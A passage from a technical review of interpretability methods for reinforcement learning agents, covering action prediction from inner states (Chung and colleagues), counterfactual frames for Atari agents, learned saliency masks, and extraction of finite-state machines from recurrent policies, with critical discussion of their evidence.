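- For action prediction, y is the list of coming actions, (aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊₅).
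- For event prediction, y is 1 if the agent steps on a tile marked blue within those five steps, and 0 otherwise.

The baseline network received only the current observation oₜ and action aₜ. A second network also received the agent's inner state, meaning the intermediate computations that led to aₜ. Both were tested on new levels. Because the baseline was also given aₜ, the second network could not outperform it just by predicting the agent's current action.

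The four agents differ in how much they plan, and the researchers took something different from each.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planning: a search program tries out moves in a learned model of the environment | The imagined sequence of moves (rollout) that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit planning in a learned model, with a search procedure that is also learned | All its rollouts |
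| DRC | Implicit planning: no model and no search program, but it behaves as if it planned | The hidden states of its recurrent network |
| IMPALA | No planning and no memory | The last convolutional layer |

Chung and colleagues chose the part of each agent that they expected to help most with prediction. A planner's rollout lists moves that the agent has considered, so it nearly gives the later actions outright. If DRC has a plan, its recurrent memory is probably where the plan is stored. IMPALA's last convolutional layer holds its most processed representation of the board.

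The first two entries are not activations in the sense used so far. Anyone can read a rollout without an auxiliary network, so a gain from MuZero's rollouts is weak evidence about whether hidden layers are readable.

### How much the inner state added

For MuZero, the inner state raised the accuracy of action prediction from 40% to 87%. One way to express such a gain is as a share of the possible improvement, similar to a measure that *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses for probes:

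(0.87 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.78

The rollout therefore removed 78% of the baseline's errors. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because MuZero searches again at every step and may select different moves from those in its earlier search.

Chung and colleagues plot the other results and describe them in words. Inner states helped much more with the two explicit planners than with the other agents. The gain for DRC was moderate. Chung and colleagues also describe the gain for IMPALA as moderate in the paper, but as minimal in their slides, so it seems safest to treat it as small.

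For predictions about the blue tile, the inner states of the explicit planners again helped, while those of DRC and IMPALA added nothing. According to the slides, this is because these two agents probably ignore the tile. A rollout can help even if the agent doesn't register the tile, because its moves show where the agent is heading and the predictor can check whether that route crosses the tile.

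### Running the agent in a learned model

The rival approach gives the predictor simulated rollouts instead of information from the agent's hidden layers. Chung and colleagues produced these rollouts by training a separate model of the environment and running the agent inside it. They compare the two approaches to studying an animal by recording its neural activity or by watching it in an artificial environment. If the model were perfect, the share of simulated runs in which an event occurred would converge on the event's true probability. They expected the inner-state approach to perform better unless the model was very close to perfect.

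With an accurate model, simulation worked very well for DRC and IMPALA, better than the inner-state approach did for the explicit planners. But that comparison is between different agents, and some agents are easier to predict than others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* describes a related problem with probes, which can look good because an agent stays in a small set of states. Comparing each agent with its own baseline is safer.

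Chung and colleagues then made simulation harder in three ways: using a smaller environment model, making the environment random, and hiding part of the board. Inner states generally held up better than simulation, at least for predicting actions, but the results for the blue tile were more mixed. DRC and IMPALA learned to act in the real game, so a flawed simulator can show them boards that make no sense and lead them to choose actions they would never take in play. Explicit planners learn to work with an imperfect model, and their rollouts remain useful even when some of the imagined boards are wrong.

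For a monitor, the choice depends largely on the environment. Simulation is attractive for a board game because a network can learn the rules almost exactly. A model of city traffic will be much less accurate.

### When activations can add information

Even if a predictor does better with the activations than without them, whether the activations contained anything new depends on whether the agent has a memory.

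A memoryless agent such as IMPALA computes hₜ = f(oₜ). Anyone with the observation and the agent's weights can calculate the activations, so

I(y; hₜ | oₜ, aₜ) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much hₜ reduces uncertainty about y given oₜ and aₜ. It is zero for every y if f is deterministic.

In standard Sokoban the rules are deterministic too. If T stands for the rules and the agent always takes its most likely action, then

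oₜ₊₁ = T(oₜ, aₜ)  and  aₜ₊₁ = π(f(oₜ₊₁))

Repeating these two steps gives all five coming actions. A large enough observation-only network with enough data could learn the whole computation, and the activations would then not improve the predictions. Simulation does so well here because it performs the same computation with a learned version of T.

Real predictors have limited size and data, and f has already done some of their work. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the difference with an encrypted document. It carries exactly as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only the decrypted one is of any use to most readers. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on the set V of predictors allowed, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about y, given some input r, is the lowest average error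 that any member of the set can reach:

H_V(y | r) = min over g in V of E[−log g(y | r)]

Processing an observation can lower the auxiliary network's prediction error, even though it can't add mutual information with the agent's later actions. An IMPALA agent's actions can therefore be easier to predict from its activations than from the observation. If the agent has no memory, such an improvement means only that the activations make information already in the observation easier to use.

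The same paper recommends training one probe on the baseline and the activations together, then subtracting the score of a probe trained on the baseline alone, as in Chung and colleagues' comparison. Many studies instead score the activations by themselves, which penalises a layer for dropping facts that the baseline already supplies. The choice of method affects the results for ELMo, whose first layer had seemed to hold more about parts of speech than its second. With a probe that received only a layer's activations, the first layer beat the plain word vectors by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. The gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits when the probe also received the word vectors, which halved the gap between the layers.

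*The Right Future for Action* (2026) shows how much the format of a representation matters by comparing three frozen image encoders on the same observations. Linear probes predicted the next few actions with an R² of 0.432, 0.410 and 0.270. No encoder's output can contain more information about the action than the image does, but the encoders differ in which information they keep and how accessible they make it.

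### What a memory can add

A recurrent agent's activations can contain something that the current observation lacks. Suppose that a key lies in room A or room B throughout an episode, with even odds at the start. At each step the agent gets a blurred glimpse that points to the correct room 80% of the time. The log of the odds in favour of A, written ℓ, then follows

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + log(p(oₜ | A) / p(oₜ | B))

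After three glimpses that all point to A, the odds in favor of A are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. The latest glimpse alone gives only 80%. A memory that stores ℓ accumulates the evidence from all three glimpses using only addition.

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a linear recurrent filter can exactly reproduce the scores that softmax turns into the agent's ideal belief, provided the environment's hidden state changes by a deterministic rule. The ideal belief is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far, and it is all an optimal policy needs. The proof concerns filters that the researchers constructed, so it doesn't show whether a trained agent has learned one.

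The whole Sokoban board is visible, so DRC doesn't have to remember anything out of view, but its hidden state hₜ can still help predict its actions. DRC's next action depends on both hₜ and the next board, so it could reach the same board twice with different hidden states and act differently each time. A network given only the observation can't distinguish the two cases, however large it is.

DRC's moderate gain may therefore come both from information that a single observation lacks and from information that is easier to decode from the activations. Comparing against a single observation doesn't separate these two effects, but giving the baseline the earlier observations would help. With the full history and the agent's weights, the baseline could in principle reconstruct hₜ, so any remaining advantage of the activations would come from their format.

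### What later work found

DRC's memory may help only moderately partly because of how it stores plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to predict a DRC agent's action one to ten steps ahead from its entire memory at one layer. They did only slightly better than linear probes on the raw observation. The agent attaches its plans to squares of the board and apparently doesn't keep a timed list of moves such as "left, left, up". A linear probe can't easily turn a map of routes into a sequence of moves, though Chung and colleagues' deep predictor may have managed part of that conversion.

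In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to forage in an arena of 96 by 96 squares while seeing only a window of 9 by 11. Linear decoders applied to the 512 numbers in an agent's memory could estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than a baseline built from average displacement. But the researchers had also trained these agents to report their current position. Without this extra task, decoding fell to chance, so this training had put the information in the memory. The task also improved the agents' performance in large arenas.

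Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the decoded future positions as evidence of planning. This is generous, because an agent's position 50 steps later can be predicted fairly well from its current position, especially when it periodically returns to its starting point, as these agents did. A decoder that received only the current position would have been a better baseline.

Researchers have asked the same question about language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to predict later tokens (words or pieces of words) in ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes in all three models tested were no longer distinguishable from a baseline that uses only how common each token is. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studied language models carrying out household tasks in a text simulator and found that a plan's trace in the hidden states shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first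 and second actions. A probe on the hidden states predicted the strength of this trace with an R² of 0.847, but a baseline using only the number of steps since the plan was made had an R² of 0.575. Some of a probe's apparent success at predicting a reinforcement learning agent's later actions may likewise come from information about how far the episode has run.

### A correct prediction without a reason

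A perfect simulation of the agent would predict every action but explain none of them, because it would just be another copy of the policy. MuZero's rollouts are more informative: we can see from them what the agent is about to do, though not which features of the board made it prefer one route over another.

Even a correct prediction can mislead. For example, a monitor might correctly predict that the agent will step on the blue tile within five moves, and a person watching could easily conclude that the agent is trying to reach it. But if Chung and colleagues are right that DRC and IMPALA ignore the tile, it is just on the way to a box.

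The same ambiguity arises when an object does matter to the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids that it could see in full. Probes on its activations identified the next move with 66.49% accuracy, against 25% for guessing among four directions. A network that reads the grid would have been a harder baseline to beat. In levels where a locked door blocked the goal, the model picked up the key every time. Predicting that it would fetch the key would therefore always have been correct, but equally so whether the model understood what the key was for or simply went to keys.

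Arghal and colleagues separated the two by removing the door, which made the key useless. The model then took the key in only 17% of runs, so most of its key-fetching did depend on the door. But of the moves that didn't lead efficiently towards the goal, 75% went towards the key. Some attraction to the key therefore remained even when it had no use, which accurate prediction in the levels with doors would not have revealed.

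Changing the level shows which features of the environment affect an agent's behaviour. Editing the activations can similarly show which patterns in them affect behaviour. *When Does Reward Teach State?* makes such edits and uses random shifts of the same size as a control. Chung and colleagues did not test their predictors this way, so their gains show that inner states help predict actions, but not which information in those states the agent acted on.

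## Pictures generated from an Atari agent's activations

Arghal and colleagues removed the door from a level to find out why a model fetched a key, but they had to think of that change themselves. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to propose the change. Given a frame from an Atari game and the action the agent chose, the network draws a "counterfactual state", a similar frame in which the agent should act differently. If the agent moved left and the new frame differs only in that an enemy is gone, a viewer may conclude that the agent moved left because of the enemy. The 2022 survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* credits Olson and colleagues with the first method for generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents.

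*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) kept the same design and tested more carefully whether it helps people.

### Separating the action from the rest of the frame

The agent's network takes the last four frames in grey and passes them through four convolutional layers to a layer of 256 units. The activations of that layer are z, and one more layer turns them into action probabilities p:

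z = A(s)  and  p = π(z)

Here s is the game frame. Olson and colleagues recorded a trained agent for 25 million steps, having it act randomly a fifth of the time to make the data more varied. They then trained several networks on this data.

An encoder E compresses the current frame into 16 numbers. A generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities, and training reduces the error

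L_AE = (1/N) · Σ ‖G(E(s), p) − s‖²

The plan is to change p afterwards to get a frame that suits another action. This fails with this loss alone, because the 16 numbers are enough to redraw the frame, so the generator learns to ignore p.

A discriminator D solves this problem. It learns to predict the action probabilities from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible:

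L_D = (1/N) · Σ ‖D(E(s)) − p‖²

L_Adv = −(λ/N) · Σ H(D(E(s)))

H is the entropy, which is highest when every action has the same probability. As D improves, the encoder has to drop more of the information that reveals the action. Ideally, E(s) holds only the parts of the frame unrelated to the action, and the generator has to infer the rest from p.

The weight λ sets how strongly training enforces this. If λ is too small, changing p hardly alters the picture, and if it is too large, the picture becomes distorted. Olson and colleagues used 50 for most agents and 100 for one to make the changes easier to see. The size of a visible change therefore depends on λ as well as on the agent.

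### Searching for nearby activations

The generator needs new action probabilities. Setting the desired action to 100% would give it an input unlike those it trained on, so Olson and colleagues search for activations close to z at which the agent would prefer the desired action a′. A direct search through z tends to reach combinations of values that never occur in play. To avoid them, a Wasserstein autoencoder converts z into 128 numbers and back, with the loss

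L_WAE = (1/N) · Σ ‖D_W(E_W(z)) − z‖² + MMD

The last term, the maximum mean discrepancy, pushes the codes towards a regular distribution with fewer gaps. When the agent acted on the restored activations D_W(E_W(z)) instead of z, its average score stayed the same, which is good evidence that the autoencoder keeps the information the agent needs.

The search starts at the code for the current frame and uses gradient descent to find

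z_w* = argmin { ‖z_w − E_W(z)‖² + log(1 − π(D_W(z_w), a′)) }

The first term keeps the new code close to the old one, and the second term falls as the probability of a′ rises. Decoding z_w* gives new activations, which give new action probabilities p*. The final picture is G(E(s), p*).

The generator receives only p*, which in Space Invaders is six numbers, and not the new activations. If two different situations would lead the agent to the same probabilities, p* doesn't identify which one the search found. Olson and colleagues also tried passing the new activations, z_w*, to the generator, but they saw no difference in picture quality and chose the simpler version. But picture quality doesn't show whether they were right to leave z_w* out, because a convincing frame may still give the wrong reason for the agent's choice.

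### What the pictures showed

The method produced some easily readable examples in four games:

- In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of squares by landing on them, the agent would jump up and left if the square to its upper right had already changed colour.
- In Seaquest, the agent would turn its submarine around and fire if an enemy appeared on the left.
- In Crazy Climber, it would climb if the enemy above it were gone.
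- In Space Invaders, it would act differently if its ship were in another position or some enemies were missing.

Some pictures were also clearly wrong. One Seaquest picture contained two submarines, which never appeared together in the training frames. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared, because they cover so few pixels that leaving them out adds little to the error. To reduce this, Olson and colleagues ignored errors of up to two brightness levels out of 256, so that thousands of slightly wrong background pixels would no longer outweigh a missing shot.

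### Did they help people understand the agent?

Thirty people without expertise in machine learning rated Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a cut-down version of the method 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the real and generated frames, but the gap of almost a full point is a reason not to treat them as equally realistic.

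In the 2019 study, participants also rated their understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten generated frames. The ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098). Olson and colleagues acknowledged that an objective measure would be better, and they used one in 2021.

The researchers trained a second Space Invaders agent with the player's ship hidden from it. The two agents had almost the same average score, and people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching. Sixty new participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was faulty and what it couldn't see. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and answered again. Half of the participants saw explanations with generated frames. The other half saw real frames instead, each chosen from 25 million by finding the frame whose z was closest to the original's among those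 where the agent had taken a different action.

| Participants who | Generated frames | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found it afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the hidden object afterwards | 60% | 17% |

Guessing both answers would succeed 12.5% of the time. Participants who saw real frames did so badly because even the nearest frame often differed from the original in many ways, including the position of the ship. In the generated frames for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, so participants could work out from ten such pictures that its position didn't matter. A chart of their own earlier answers also helped them, and some said the chart had influenced them most.

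This is a strong result for finding a blind spot, but it doesn't show that any single picture is correct. A viewer can notice that the ship always stays put even if the agent wouldn't take the intended action in any of the frames.

### Does the agent take the promised action?

By definition, a counterfactual state is one in which the agent chooses a′, so the obvious test is to show the agent the generated frame. Olson and colleagues decided against using the agent's probability of a′ as a measure. They argued that it can also be high for an obviously fake image, or for an adversarial example, which is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to alter a network's output. That is a good reason not to rely on a high probability alone, but a low probability would still show that the frame is not a counterfactual state.

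Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, ran the test in *GANterfactual-RL* and also tested a new method of their own. The table shows the share of generated frames for which the agent took the intended action.

| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | Huber and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, standard reward | 28% | 59% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% |
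| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, ship hidden | 17% | 53% |

An agent choosing at random would take the intended action 20% of the time with the five actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 17% of the time with the six in Space Invaders. Most of the older method's results are no better than chance.

The test is somewhat harsh because the agents need four consecutive frames and the generators draw only one, which Huber and colleagues copied four times. The agent then sees a game in which nothing moves, so it can't tell which way a ghost is going. Copying original frames four times and counting how often the agent still takes its original action would show how much this matters. The lack of motion can't fully explain the older method's poor results, though, because the newer method did much better under the same conditions.

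Huber and colleagues suggest that the main problem is the training objective. The older method's loss does not require the finished picture to make the agent take the chosen action. The search checks the action at the new activations D_W(z_w*), but the agent may compute quite different activations when it sees the picture.

Their own method builds the action into the training of the picture. They sort recorded frames by the agent's action and treat each group as a style of image, then train a StarGAN, a network designed to translate images between several styles. Its discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator has to produce frames that look real and that the discriminator assigns to a′. It also has to be able to undo its changes, which a third loss measures:

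L_rec = average of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

The success rate also depended on the choice of training frames. For the standard Ms. Pac-Man agent, it fell from 59% to 45% when Huber and colleagues did not remove duplicate frames or balance the actions.

Between 30% and 54% of the new pictures still fail. One likely reason is that the generator is trained on feedback from the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than from the agent itself. The method uses only the agent's frames and actions, not its activations. The improvement therefore came from training more directly on behaviour, and provides little evidence of what a picture can reveal about the hidden layers.

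Huber and colleagues repeated the comparison with people, who had to pick the object that mattered most to each of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents. Participants averaged 0.8 out of three points without explanations, 1.18 with the older pictures and 1.65 with the new ones. Neither set of pictures helped them choose which agent was better at scoring points or at surviving. Pictures that usually failed the action test still went along with higher scores on the object task, which is another reason not to measure faithfulness by people's success.

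### Details that the agent ignores

A picture can pass the action test and still mislead. In the door-and-lamp example, the lamp matches the door in 90% of states, so it helps predict the action. Training against the discriminator therefore pushes the encoder to discard the lamp along with the door. The generator then has to reconstruct the lamp from the action probabilities. For "forward", it minimizes squared error by drawing the lamp at 90% brightness.

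Suppose the door is closed, the lamp is dark, and someone asks for a picture in which the agent would go forward. The generator draws an open door and a lit lamp. The agent goes forward when shown this picture, so a viewer will reasonably think that both changes mattered. Huber and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because its discriminator can also use the lamp to predict the action. Their loss discourages needless changes, but it can't separate the change the agent responds to from one that is only correlated with it.

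The experiment with the hidden ship is the researchers' best check on this. Both methods sometimes moved the ship for the normal agent but never for the faulty agent, which couldn't see it. But the experiment tests only one object, and the ship's position may have been a poor predictor of the faulty agent's actions. A harder test would use an object that the agent ignores but that usually appears alongside something important. A simple remedy is to undo one change at a time and show the agent the picture again.

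Redrawing the whole frame adds another source of error. In Ms. Pac-Man, Olson and colleagues' method left only about a third of the pixel values unchanged, although most of the changes were small. Participants saw coloured highlights marking the difference between the original frame and the generated one, so the highlights could include drawing errors as well as changes linked to the action. Comparing the generated frame with the generator's reconstruction of the original, G(E(s), p), should cancel many of those errors.

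### Hiding what doesn't change the action

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of invented objects by only hiding parts of the real frame. Their auxiliary network produces a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. It consists of the trained agent's own convolutional layers f, which stay frozen, and a new decoder d:

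m = σ(d(f(s)))  and  s̃ = m ⊙ s

The function σ keeps the mask values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and 0 turns it black. Shi and colleagues trained the decoder on 50,000 recorded frames to minimise

L = Σ [ ½‖a(s̃) − a(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁ ]

where a(s) is the agent's output for frame s, such as a car's speed and steering angle. The first term is low when the agent acts the same way on the masked frame. This is close to a measure of fidelity, except that the agent stands in for itself with less to look at. The second term adds up the mask values, so every visible pixel has a cost.

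Without the second term, a mask of all ones would score perfectly but would not show which regions matter. A very large α would favour a black screen. Raising α between these extremes shows which regions the action depends on most. In the Duckietown driving simulator, the mask shrank towards the inner edges of the lane markings as α increased, and kept nearby markings longer than distant ones.

With this objective, the decoder correctly learns to hide the lamp, because hiding it reduces the penalty by α times the lamp's area and doesn't change the action. The mask's training can distinguish the lamp from the door because it runs the agent on altered frames, whereas the generators learned only from recorded frames and actions.

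### Black pixels and unfamiliar frames

Masking turns pixels black, so it doesn't change an object that is already black. If a closed door is black, the mask can hide it even when the door is what makes the agent wait. Shi and colleagues had this problem in Tennis, where an important object was black, and fixed it by adding a small value to every pixel before applying the mask. However, a mask still cannot mark an absence. If an agent goes straight because there is no ghost ahead, there is no ghost to leave visible.

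A mostly black frame is also unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the agent may reach the same action through a different computation. The decoder could even learn to exploit this, because it receives the agent's features, which largely determine the action, and training rewards any mask that reproduces that action. For example, the shape of the cut-out might make the agent steer left even though the pixels inside it play no part in normal driving.

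Shi and colleagues have some evidence against the worst version of this problem. They trained the driving agent on one map and tested it on ten, including the original. The agent earned a higher average return with masked frames than with full frames on every map except one. Its good driving on new maps suggests that the masked frames don't confuse it. Agreement on the training frames would prove little, because the decoder was trained to produce it.

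However, the higher returns are a problem for the explanation. If the hidden regions had no effect on the agent, the two returns should have been about equal. Unless the differences are noise (there were 15 episodes per map), removing the background improved the agent's actions. In that case, the mask shows what is enough for good driving but leaves out some of what influenced the original agent.

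On two unfamiliar maps, the agent got stuck at a left turn beside grass and a lake, neither of which it had seen at a corner in training. The masks there gradually lost the white edge line and began to include the grass and the lake. This shift is a plausible explanation for the mistake, and it would be easy to test by replacing the lake with plain road surroundings and seeing whether the agent makes the turn.

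Shi and colleagues also compared their masks with two common ways of marking important pixels. One uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. The other blurs small patches and records the effect. They trained new policies that could see only the pixels each method had kept:

| Game | Learned mask | Blurred patches | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
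| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The learned masks preserve more of what a player needs. But a new policy may use those pixels differently from the original agent, and it might also learn from the shape of the mask, which comes from the original agent's features. The scores are therefore better evidence about what playing the game requires than about how the original agent plays it.

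Shi and colleagues labelled the right edge line and the centre line as the features a driver should use, then scored masks by how much of the lines they kept and how much background they removed. The product of the two scores accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in return across masks on four maps. Masks that match a human driver's expectations therefore tend to support better driving, but this doesn't establish that the agent normally relies on those lines.

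Filling the hidden regions with something realistic would be less disruptive than painting them black. Researchers had already done this for photographs with generative models, but Olson and colleagues argued that it works poorly for Atari because a local replacement easily breaks the rules of the game. Since the simulator implements those rules, researchers can use it to make better replacements. They can move the ghost or remove the lake in the game, let a few frames pass so that the agent receives a normal sequence, and record what the agent does.

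## Turning a recurrent agent into a finite-state machine

Moving a ghost in the simulator tests how an agent responds to what is on the screen. A recurrent agent also acts on what it remembers, and its memory isn't an image that we can edit. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) proposed replacing the memory's continuous numbers with a limited set of codes, which turns the whole agent into a table of states and transitions. For Pong, the table has only 30 cells.

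### Moore machines

The table describes a Moore machine, which consists of:

- a finite set of states Ĥ, including a starting state ĥ₀
- a finite set of observation symbols Ô
- a finite set of actions A
- a transition function δ̂, which gives the next state from the last state and the new observation
- a policy π̂, which assigns one action to each state.

It runs by repeating two steps:

ĥₜ = δ̂(ĥₜ₋₁, ôₜ)  and  aₜ = π̂(ĥₜ)

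These equations have the same form as those for a recurrent agent, but every quantity now comes from a finite list.

A robot that drives down a corridor until it bumps into the wall and then drives back can be described by a machine with two states, "forward" and "back", and two observations, "bump" and "nothing". A bump moves the machine from "forward" to "back", where it stays. The robot uses memory, because it responds to "nothing" differently in the two states. It would be reacting only to the present if each observation led to the same state from everywhere, and ignoring its observations if they all had the same effect. A reader can see from a transition table whether an agent uses its memory and its observations, but can't see this in a continuous memory of 32 numbers.

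### Inserting the codes

In the Atari agents of Koul and colleagues, convolutional layers turn each frame into a list of features, and a recurrent layer combines the features with the previous memory. The conversion has six steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its features and memory at every time step. For Atari, Koul and colleagues let the agent play normally for a while in each episode and then mixed in 30% random actions, to make the recordings more varied.
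2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memory. Each has a middle layer whose units can only take the values −1, 0 and +1. Koul and colleagues call such a network a quantized bottleneck network.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the agent in place of its connections. The recurrent layer now receives rebuilt features and a rebuilt memory.
4. If the agent plays worse, fine-tune it on the recorded play until its action probabilities match those of the original agent. This proved more stable than training it to pick the same action.
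5. Run the modified agent and list every transition it makes, with the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action. The list fills a table with a row for each state and a column for each observation.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions from then on, and observations that have the same effect in every state.

For an input vector v, each autoencoder computes

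b(v) = D(round(E(v)))

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. Rounding causes a problem in training, because a tiny change in a unit's value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Koul and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

They also had to make zero easy to reach. The usual function for keeping a unit between −1 and 1 is tanh, which is steepest at zero, so units tend to move away from that value. They replaced it with

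φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

At x = 0.3 this gives 1.5 × 0.291 − 0.5 × 0.716 ≈ 0.08, which rounds to 0. At x = 1.5 it gives 1.5 × 0.905 − 0.5 × 1.000 ≈ 0.86, which rounds to 1. The slopes of the two terms cancel at x = 0, so the curve is flat there. Inputs up to about 0.8 round to 0, compared with about 0.55 for tanh.

A memory code with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁰, which is too many states for a useful machine. But only the codes that occur in play become states, and one conversion of the Pong agent produced 373 of them.

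### Tests with known answers

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small tasks for which they knew the correct machine. The networks in these tests learned by imitating the best policy, not by reinforcement learning. At every step the task is in one of four hidden modes, and the network has to choose the action that belongs to the current mode. Its observation is a number between 0 and 1. The three versions of the task require different kinds of memory:

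- In Amnesia, the observation always identifies the mode, so memory is unnecessary.
- In Blind, the observation is random and the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the network has to count steps.
- In Tracker, the observation identifies the mode only on the mode's first step. The network has to remember it and count how long it has lasted.

For each task, they tried all four combinations of 4 or 8 units in the two codes. In 11 of the 12 cases, the minimised machine was correct: 4 states and 4 observations for Amnesia, 10 states and 1 observation for Blind, and 10 states and 4 observations for Tracker. The exception was Tracker with 4 units in both codes, which reached only 98% accuracy. With either autoencoder inserted alone, the network still performed perfectly, so the errors of the two must have combined. The loss of accuracy was small, but the minimised machine had 50 states instead of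 10, which makes it far harder to read.

A second set of tests used the Tomita grammars, seven standard rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. One rule accepts strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states to check. With 16 units in the memory code, the method found exactly those four. With 8 units, it produced 115 states and an accuracy of 96%. Another rule accepts strings in which the difference between the numbers of ones and zeros is a multiple of three. Three states are enough, but the extracted machines had 11 or 12. The original network was only 99% accurate on this rule, so the extra states may partly reflect its mistakes.

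### What the Atari machines showed

Nobody knew the correct machine for the six Atari agents. For each game, the table gives the code size that scored best. Where several code sizes tied, it gives the one that produced the smallest machine.

| Game | Original agent's score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
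| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Pong, each of the ten observation symbols determined the next state, regardless of the previous one. Koul and colleagues concluded that this agent needs no memory and maps frames directly to actions, like the network for Amnesia. The machine's small number of states, three, is unsurprising because Pong had three available actions and a machine without memory needs only one state per action. All the information about why the agent acts is in the ten observation symbols.

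In Freeway and Bowling, by contrast, the machines had a single observation symbol, so the action depended only on how far the episode had run. The Freeway agent always moved up, which a viewer could have noticed by watching it play. The Bowling agent performed an opening sequence and then repeated a loop of actions, which is much harder to notice. A probe might still have located the ball or the pins in the Bowling agent's activations, even though the agent doesn't use their positions to choose its actions.

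The machines for the other three games used both memory and observations.

### Why insertion is a stronger test than imitation

Researchers had extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks since the 1990s, often by dividing the space of memory vectors into a grid or clusters. But those machines ran separately from the network. A separate machine can match an agent's actions while relying on different information, for instance by counting time steps instead of tracking the ball as the agent does.

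An inserted code can hold only what the agent's layers have computed, and the remaining layers must act on it. If the code loses something they need, the agent plays worse. An unchanged score before any fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that the code preserves what the agent needs to play. Before fine-tuning, the score was unchanged in Freeway and Bowling and nearly unchanged in Pong.

The code may also preserve things the agent doesn't use, because the autoencoder learns to rebuild all the activations. Minimisation can remove some of these. In the door-and-lamp example, the door can be open or closed and the lamp lit or dark, which gives four codes. Both codes with an open door lead to "forward" and both with a closed door lead to "wait", so minimisation merges the four states into two and removes the lamp from the machine.

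### Fine-tuning, compounding errors and missing labels

Fine-tuning weakens the argument for insertion, because the machine then describes the fine-tuned network and not the original agent. In Pong, fine-tuning added one point. In Breakout, insertion cut the score from 773 to 32, and fine-tuning raised it to 423, so the network relearned most of what the Breakout machine does well with the codes in place. The network learned this from the original agent's action probabilities, as a separate imitator would, and may have found a different way to produce them.

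Equal scores don't guarantee equal actions either, and small differences compound over an episode. If a substitute disagrees with the agent in 1% of steps and the disagreements are independent, the share of 100-step episodes without any is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. Over 500 steps it is less than 1%. A single disagreement may be harmless, but it can also lead to situations that are missing from the recordings, where the substitute is less reliable. A discrete memory adds to the risk because a wrong code at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

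The calculation is only a rough guide because real errors tend to cluster in unusual states. After the Breakout agent clears the first board, it has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders were trained on few such moments and reconstructed them badly, so the converted agent never pressed the button and the game timed out, a mistake that would barely lower average fidelity.

The codes also have no labels. A table can show that observation 7 leads to state 2, but someone still has to look at the frames assigned to observation 7 and work out what they have in common. Koul and colleagues had not attempted this for any of the Atari games.

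### States that minimisation should not have merged

Three years later, two of the original researchers and new colleagues reported in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) that the minimised machines were very hard to interpret. Minimisation merges states whenever the resulting machine is logically equivalent, regardless of what the frames show. In Ms. Pac-Man, the frames at one merged state came from the beginning of the game and from near its end, and included one with a ghost right next to the player and another with no threat.

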